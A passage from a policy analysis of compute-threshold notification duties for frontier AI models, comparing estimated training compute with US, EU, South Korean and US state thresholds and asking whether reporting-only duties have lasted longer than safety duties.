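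GPT-5, released in August 2025, is the most important case because it was OpenAI's leading model at the time. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. Until 2024, developers typically spent about a hundred times as much on pre-training as on post-training. New methods of training models to reason then made post-training far more productive. As a rough illustration, Epoch AI suggests that $20 million of pre-training plus $2 million of the new post-training could match $200 million of pre-training plus $2 million of the older kind.

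A saving that large could take a model from above the US threshold to below it. Epoch AI's list puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. If that is right, GPT-5 was also below the US threshold of 10^26, though OpenAI would still have had to notify the EU of it. GPT-4 used about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch AI found that most of the best models in the next two and a half years used less than three times as much. That puts most of them between the two thresholds, so a US office relying on 10^26 would have been notified of the largest training runs but not of most of the best models.

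The drop in training compute may have been temporary. Epoch AI expected the quick gains from later-stage training to run out within little more than a year, after which developers would return to larger runs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* likewise argues that the race to scale up pre-training is not over. But the episode shows that training compute can fall from one leading model to the next.

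A developer can also stay under a threshold through distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The smaller model benefits from the larger one's training without repeating it. The EU counts the operations used to generate private training data, but these can be a small fraction of the compute used to train the larger model. In the earlier example, generating half a trillion tokens with a 400-billion-parameter model added 0.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Training Meta's Llama 3 model of about that size took nearly a hundred times as much. Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's total should include the larger model's training. If it did, almost every model trained on another's outputs could exceed the threshold, including many that pose little risk.

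Developers can also move computing from training to when somebody uses the model, by letting it reason for longer or having it try a problem many times and keep the best answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that neither the EU threshold nor Britain's non-binding code covers this. It also cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who list this as one of four ways to reach frontier capabilities below a training threshold. The other three are fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models and enlarging an existing model.

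A large amount of compute falls outside the count. Kumar and Manning assume that released models take 40% of AI compute in 2025 and 2026, and that the rest goes to serving customers, experiments and other uses, though they say such estimates vary widely. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's spending on all research compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025. It thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included, even though its final training run took less.

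Epoch AI counts only models that the public knows about, so its counts omit any that a company keeps for internal use. In 2025, Epoch AI thought that the largest models usually become public, but often some time after training. This gap matters more than the others for notification, because a regulator can test a distilled model after release but may never learn of an internal one unless the company has to report it.

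### Outside estimates and secrecy

Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameters, dataset sizes or training times for several of their most resource-intensive models, so outsiders lack the inputs for the usual formulas for estimating training compute. Developers have not directly reported training compute for the recent US models in its data either.

Epoch AI's mid-2025 list shows the effect. Epoch AI rates nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision, none of them for models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. All ten estimates it rates as speculative are for models from those three companies. For many of the other estimates, Epoch AI infers compute from test scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method put one version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, above the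 EU threshold, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24.

As far as outsiders can tell, GPT-4.5 could easily be on either side of the US threshold of 10^26 operations. The list puts it below, but Epoch AI's later article uses about $200 million as an illustrative cost of its pre-training, which would buy almost 3 × 10^26 operations at the rental price Heim and Koessler assumed. That price was optimistically low, so the real number is probably lower. Across its database, Epoch AI allows for errors of up to threefold in "confident" entries and thirtyfold in "speculative" ones, whereas a provider reporting to the European Commission has to be accurate to within 30%.

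Outside counts are weakest for the companies where a notice would add most, because those companies are secretive. This is a good argument for a duty to notify, but it has limits. Outsiders already know that GPT-5 used more than 10^25 FLOP. A notice would help by giving exact figures, settling whether models near a threshold crossed it, and revealing runs that outsiders don't yet know about. Officials would also have to trust the figures, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that no existing regime has an independent technical way to check reported compute or discover undisclosed runs.

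### Ways to adjust the duty

The simplest remedy is to raise the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that Erben and colleagues recommend 10^26 for the EU, with periodic review, and that the AI Act has no formula for automatic adjustment. A higher threshold would greatly reduce the number of companies with safety duties. Raising it for notification would save little effort and deprive regulators of much information, since only two of the 33 models on the mid-2025 list have estimates above 10^26. The EU could keep notification at 10^25 and raise only the threshold for safety duties, but it would have to separate the two obligations, which the Act now ties together.

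Kumar and Manning also examine a threshold that moves with the largest training run. Every three months, for example, a regulator could require reports on any new model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used for the largest existing model. They forecast that this would cover a fairly constant 14 to 16 models a year up to 2028, with a plausible range of 6 to 35. The regulator would have to know the size of the largest run, so the threshold would stay too low if a company hid a record run. A very large disclosed run would also raise the threshold for competitors, even though their models would be no less dangerous than before.

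An authority could instead rank developers by all the computing they use, including for experiments, internal models and answering users' queries, and require reports from the top few. Outsiders can already make a rough ranking. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, published in September 2026, estimates the totals for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI from financial filings, disclosed power capacity and data centre research. But a company cannot work out its own rank without knowing its competitors' totals, so the authority would have to tell it. A company with a popular service would also rise in the ranking even if it trained nothing new.

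The table applies each rule to the mid-2025 list, leaving out models for which Epoch AI gives no number from the third row.

| Rule | Who would have to report | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 33 models from 12 developers | More models every year |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | Grok-3 and perhaps Claude Opus 4 | Misses most leading models |
| At least a tenth of the largest run | 6 models from xAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Depends on knowing the largest run |
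| Largest users of computing | Probably the same five developers | Misses small developers with capable models |

New York registers companies instead of models, as Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument for regulating developers would also suggest. This keeps the number of filers small even as each company trains more models. New York's version keeps some of the weaknesses of a model threshold, because training compute still determines who must register. But once an authority has a register of a dozen companies, it can ask each of them every quarter what it plans to train, including models below any threshold.

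## Whether reporting-only duties lasted longer than safety duties

An authority can question a dozen registered companies only while the law requiring registration is in force. In theory, a reporting-only duty should be easier to keep in force than a safety duty. It costs little and affects so few companies that hardly anyone has a reason to oppose it. People who disagree about regulation can also agree on reporting, since it gives those who want strict rules a first step and those who doubt the danger evidence before they commit to anything. This second argument strongly influenced California's SB 53. *Trust but Verify* credits that law with inspiring those in New York and Illinois, so light duties may also spread more easily.

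The argument against reporting-only duties lasting longer is that few people would defend them, because a confidential notice about training compute does nothing visible for anyone outside the agency that reads it. A safety duty gives more groups a stake in keeping it, such as auditors with paying clients and companies that have already spent money on compliance. Opponents may also fight a reporting-only duty as hard as a safety duty if they expect it to lead to licensing, and they have some grounds to expect that. Hadfield and colleagues called registration a foundation for licensing, and *Trust but Verify* says SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter".

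No poll seems to have asked people to choose between reporting-only duties and safety duties, so the evidence has to come mainly from what happened to laws and proposals.

### The instruments and their fate

| Instrument | Legal form | Content | Trigger | Political sponsor | Fate by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US reports, 2023 | Executive order | Reporting only | 10^26 operations; large clusters | Biden | Revoked January 2025 |
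| US quarterly notices, 2024 | Proposed rule | Reporting only | 10^26 operations; large clusters | Biden's Commerce Department | Never finished |
| US control on model weights, 2025 | Agency rule | Export licence | 10^26 operations, closed models | Biden's Commerce Department | Abandoned May 2025 |
| EU AI Act | Regulation | Notice and safety duties | 10^25 FLOP | Commission, Parliament and member states | In force |
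| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Statute | Safety duties and reports | 10^26 FLOP, with other criteria | Both main parties | In force, without fines at first |
| California SB 1047 | Bill | Safety duties, audits, shutdown | 10^26 operations, mostly with a cost test | Senator Wiener, Democrat | Vetoed 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Statute | Published safety framework, incident reports | 10^26 operations; more above $500 million revenue | Wiener and Governor Newsom, Democrats | In force; Newsom wants more |
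| New York RAISE Act | Statute | Registration, safety framework, incident reports | 10^26 operations and $500 million revenue | Governor Hochul, Democrat | Duties begin January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Statute | Much the same, plus audits | Large frontier developers | Governor Pritzker, Democrat | Registration begins January 2027 |
| G7 reports | Voluntary | Reporting only | None | G7 governments | Running |
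| US model review, 2026 | Voluntary, under an executive order | Access to models | Secret cyber benchmark | Trump | Running |

Only the first two rows describe a compulsory reporting-only trigger. Both triggers came from the Biden administration, and the same revocation ended one and left the other without a purpose, so they are effectively one case. That is very little evidence for a general rule about reporting-only duties. The act behind New York's register also requires large developers to have and follow a safety framework, so it isn't another reporting-only case.

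### The export control on model weights

BIS published the AI Diffusion Framework on January 13, 2025, a week before Biden left office. It dealt mainly with chips, but it also controlled model weights. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, companies would need a licence to export the weights of a closed model (one whose developer does not publish the weights) trained with more than 10^26 operations. BIS would review each application with a presumption of denial.

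The rule did not cover open-weight models or closed models less powerful than the best open one, and companies could send weights to many users in a group of allied countries without applying. It also covered some closed models made abroad. If a customer based outside the allied group used weights supplied by a US cloud company to train a model above the threshold, the cloud company was supposed to make further checks.

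The licence requirement was a much heavier burden than reporting. A developer could have excellent security and still not get a licence. Chip and AI executives objected to the wider rule, and EU officials feared losing access to chips.

Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply. Two days earlier, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* summarises critics' arguments that the restrictions were too broad and that foreign competitors would take the markets American companies could not serve. BIS did not specifically address the control on weights, which left that control's formal status unclear, but no company had yet had to comply with it.

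The new administration accepted some heavy export rules. It kept the 2022 and 2023 controls on advanced chips for China, and on the day it gave up the framework it published guidance for companies on checking their customers more carefully. The chip controls can block a sale, which no compute notice could do. They probably survived because both parties wanted to slow China's military modernisation.

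### The EU amendments of 2026

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed simplifying the AI Act. The resulting *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect on July 27, 2026, and did not change the duty to notify. It amends Articles 50 and 56 but not Articles 51 to 55, which include the compute threshold, the two-week deadline, the public list and the safety duties for models with systemic risk. The Commission also keeps its power to change the threshold.

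The nearest change concerns codes of practice. The Commission must now publish its assessment of whether a code is adequate and can no longer approve one through a formal legal act. This hardly affects a company deciding whether to send a notice.

Lawmakers postponed other safety duties. The main requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, now apply from December 2, 2027, and those for systems built into regulated products apply from August 2, 2028. The Commission, however, was to start enforcing the rules on general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, The Brussels Times reported.

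The light duty survived, and so did the heavy duties on the largest models. The regulation attributes the postponement of the other heavy duties to late technical standards and to member states that had not set up their authorities in time. Providers of large models already had a code of practice to follow and a single supervisor in Brussels, so the postponement probably had more to do with whether standards and authorities were ready than with how burdensome the duties were.

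A different registration duty in the same law is more informative, although it has no compute threshold. A provider that uses an AI system in a high-risk field avoids the main safety duties if it decides that the system itself poses no significant risk, but it still has to enter the system in a public EU database. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced Proposal for Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* records that the Commission proposed to abolish this light duty. The Commission wanted only to postpone much heavier duties.

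Sixty civil society organisations, public authorities and individuals signed a letter against deleting the reporting-only duty, according to *AI Omnibus*, a statement from EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups. Mondaq reports that the Council, which represents the member states, and the Parliament both restored the duty in their negotiating positions. The final regulation keeps it but removes two items that providers had to fill in. Parliament passed the package on June 16 by 423 votes to 57, according to Digital Policy Alert.

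EDRi's *AI Omnibus deal* welcomed the rescue but complained that the public would learn less about each system. EDRi's members had good reason to care about this database, because anyone can use it to see which companies have exempted themselves from the safety duties. They could not use a confidential notice of training compute this way, so it might have fewer defenders.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

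South Korea's National Assembly approved the AI Basic Act in December 2024 after the ruling and opposition parties had agreed on it, according to MLex's *South Korea's landmark AI law to go into full force as planned* (2026). The act took effect on January 22, 2026. Its compute threshold is 10^26 FLOP, the same as in Biden's order, but it triggers safety duties. Companies above the threshold may have to manage risks and protect users throughout a system's life, and report on how they do so, according to the law firm Cooley's guide *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026).

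The threshold comes from the decree that accompanies South Korea's AI Basic Act, and accounts of the final decree conflict. Yoo (2025), in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*, reported that the science ministry would adopt the draft largely unchanged. Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* says that the signed version left out the drafted safety provisions. But the US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* describes safety obligations as in force under the act and decree together. The duties are therefore fairly certain, but the exact threshold is somewhat less certain.

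The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reported that the government believed no existing model, Korean or foreign, met the criteria for the duties. This is surprising because Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3 and Grok 4 each used more than 4 × 10^26 FLOP. The models may not meet another criterion, since compute is only one of them, or officials may not accept outside estimates.

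Enforcement is also mild. For at least a year, the ministry will not investigate companies or impose administrative penalties. After that, a company that ignores an order to correct a violation can be fined up to 30 million won, or about $20,000. *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, a commentary from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, argues that officials narrowed the law to cover as few companies as possible.

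The EU's duties for models with systemic risk had already applied for more than five months when South Korean officials called their safety requirements for frontier AI a world first. Lim Jung-wook of the Startup Alliance, an industry group, complained, "why do we have to be the first to do this?" The ministry had refused to suspend the duties, but a spokesperson promised to keep looking for ways to reduce the burden, according to The News International's *South Korea passes world’s first comprehensive AI law, reshaping global regulation*.

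The act also provides for research, data, training and help for start-ups, which gave politicians interested mainly in economic growth a reason to support it. It survived a change of president in June 2025, when the other main party took office. That party already had a majority in the assembly and had agreed to the act, so this was an easy test. Still, it shows that a safety duty can survive a change of government when both parties helped pass it.

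Since then, lawmakers have tried both to tighten and to loosen the act. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counts nine amending bills between June 22 and August 3, 2026. Kim Sung-won, a conservative, proposed letting the state designate and manage models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. Another bill would exempt companies from labelling images in which AI only corrected the colours or made a background.

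### Which comparisons isolate content

To show that content made the difference, a comparison needs two measures that were otherwise much alike.

| Pair | What they share | What differs besides content | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| US reports and US control on weights | President, agency, threshold, change of government | Legal form; the control was part of an unpopular chip rule | Both gone by May 2025 |
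| California's SB 1047 and SB 53 | State, author, governor, threshold | A year of debate; a new US president | Heavier bill vetoed, lighter one signed |
| California and Illinois | State statutes, Democratic governors | State and year | Both enacted, Illinois with audits |
| EU database entry and high-risk safety duties | Statute, amendments, lawmakers | Public access; missing standards | Entry trimmed, safety duties postponed |
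| US reports and South Korea's act | Threshold, change of president | Country, legal form, support from both parties | Light duty ended, heavier one stands |
| US reports and EU notice | Little beyond a compute threshold | Country, legal form, politics | US reports ended, EU notice stands |

The comparison between the US reports and the control on weights is the closest to an experiment. The same administration created both duties at the same threshold, and the next administration ended both, so the reporting duty did not survive even though it was light and the weights control was very heavy. The reporting duty ended on the new administration's first day, while the weights control lasted until May. That order is little evidence that the content of the duties mattered, because a president can revoke an executive order with a signature, while the weights control was part of a long and complicated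 rule.

California's two bills are the best support for the hypothesis, since the same governor vetoed the stricter one and signed the lighter one, SB 53. But they show only which duties could become law, not how long those duties lasted afterward. SB 53 also goes beyond reporting, because it requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish.

An Illinois law weakens even that support. Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, and it requires audits, as SB 1047 would have. The public did not yet know of the break-in at Hugging Face, so the incident cannot explain his signature. Opinion may have shifted in the 21 months after Newsom's veto, or the audits may have seemed acceptable because they do not begin until 2028.

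The EU pair does not show which kind of duty lasted longer. Both the database entry and the high-risk duties survived in weaker form. The database form lost two items, the high-risk duties lost more than a year of protection, and it is hard to say which loss is worse.

Comparing the US reporting duty with the EU notice duty or the Korean act does not show whether a duty's content affected how long it lasted. In both comparisons the heavier law survived, but it was also a statute with broader political support.

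### Other explanations

Whether a duty lasted corresponds more closely to its legal form than to its content. By the end of May 2025, the US government had revoked or abandoned every compulsory compute rule that relied on executive action alone, while all five statutes in the table were still law in December 2026. Repealing a statute usually takes a legislative majority, and in the EU it takes agreement between the Parliament and the member states.

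The statutes are still new, however. Biden's order lasted 448 days from signature to revocation. The EU notification duty had been in force for that long only on October 24, 2026. SB 53's duties will reach 448 days on March 25, 2027, and those in South Korea's act on April 15, 2027. The duties in New York and Illinois have not yet taken effect.

None of the three US states has had a change of governing party since passing its law. Federal pre-emption is the more immediate threat to these laws, and a reporting-only duty would give little protection, because the FRONTIER Act would bar new state rules on transparency and incident reporting as well as on audits.

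Biden's order would probably have survived, with the same content and the same weak legal form, if his party had kept the White House. In their 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal it, saying it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on AI. They objected to the whole order, which also covered subjects such as discrimination and workers' rights, so the reporting duty might have had a better chance in a law of its own.

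Trump's later policy supports this reading. His voluntary 2026 framework gives officials access to unreleased models, so his administration did not object to officials learning about them. It may still have objected to forcing companies to report.

The effect of industry opposition is harder to separate from the effect of a duty's content, because heavier duties attract more opposition. Large companies opposed SB 1047 and the control on weights, and both failed. But the Chamber of Progress failed to stop SB 53, and South Korean start-ups did not get their law suspended. Mild industry support did little to preserve duties. The leading developers that commented on BIS's quarterly notices tolerated compulsory reporting but had no strong reason to defend it politically.

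Serious incidents seem to strengthen the case for safety duties more than the case for notification duties. After the break-in at Hugging Face, Newsom's advisers called for new safety duties. None of the main US proposals that followed would require notice of a planned training run.

### What supporters and opponents said

Opponents seldom cited the cost of reporting in public. Newsom objected to SB 1047's threshold, Biden's critics objected to his use of a defence law, and the White House and CCIA objected to separate rules in different states. That last objection applies to a one-page notice as well as to an audit. These may not have been the opponents' real reasons, but if they were even partly sincere, lighter duties would not have satisfied many of them.

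The Chamber of Progress objected that SB 53 would make developers spend time on hypothetical risks. A supporter of evidence-gathering could answer that nobody can tell which risks are hypothetical without information from the companies. That answer is weaker when the authority doesn't publish the information. BIS never published a finding from its survey, so it could not show what the country would lose if the reports stopped.

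The fear that reporting leads to licensing has proved partly justified. California's governor asked for much stricter rules in SB 53's first year. But lawmakers have also loosened rules after adopting them. The EU postponed its high-risk duties before most of them took effect, and South Korea's assembly was considering lighter labelling rules within seven months after its act took effect.
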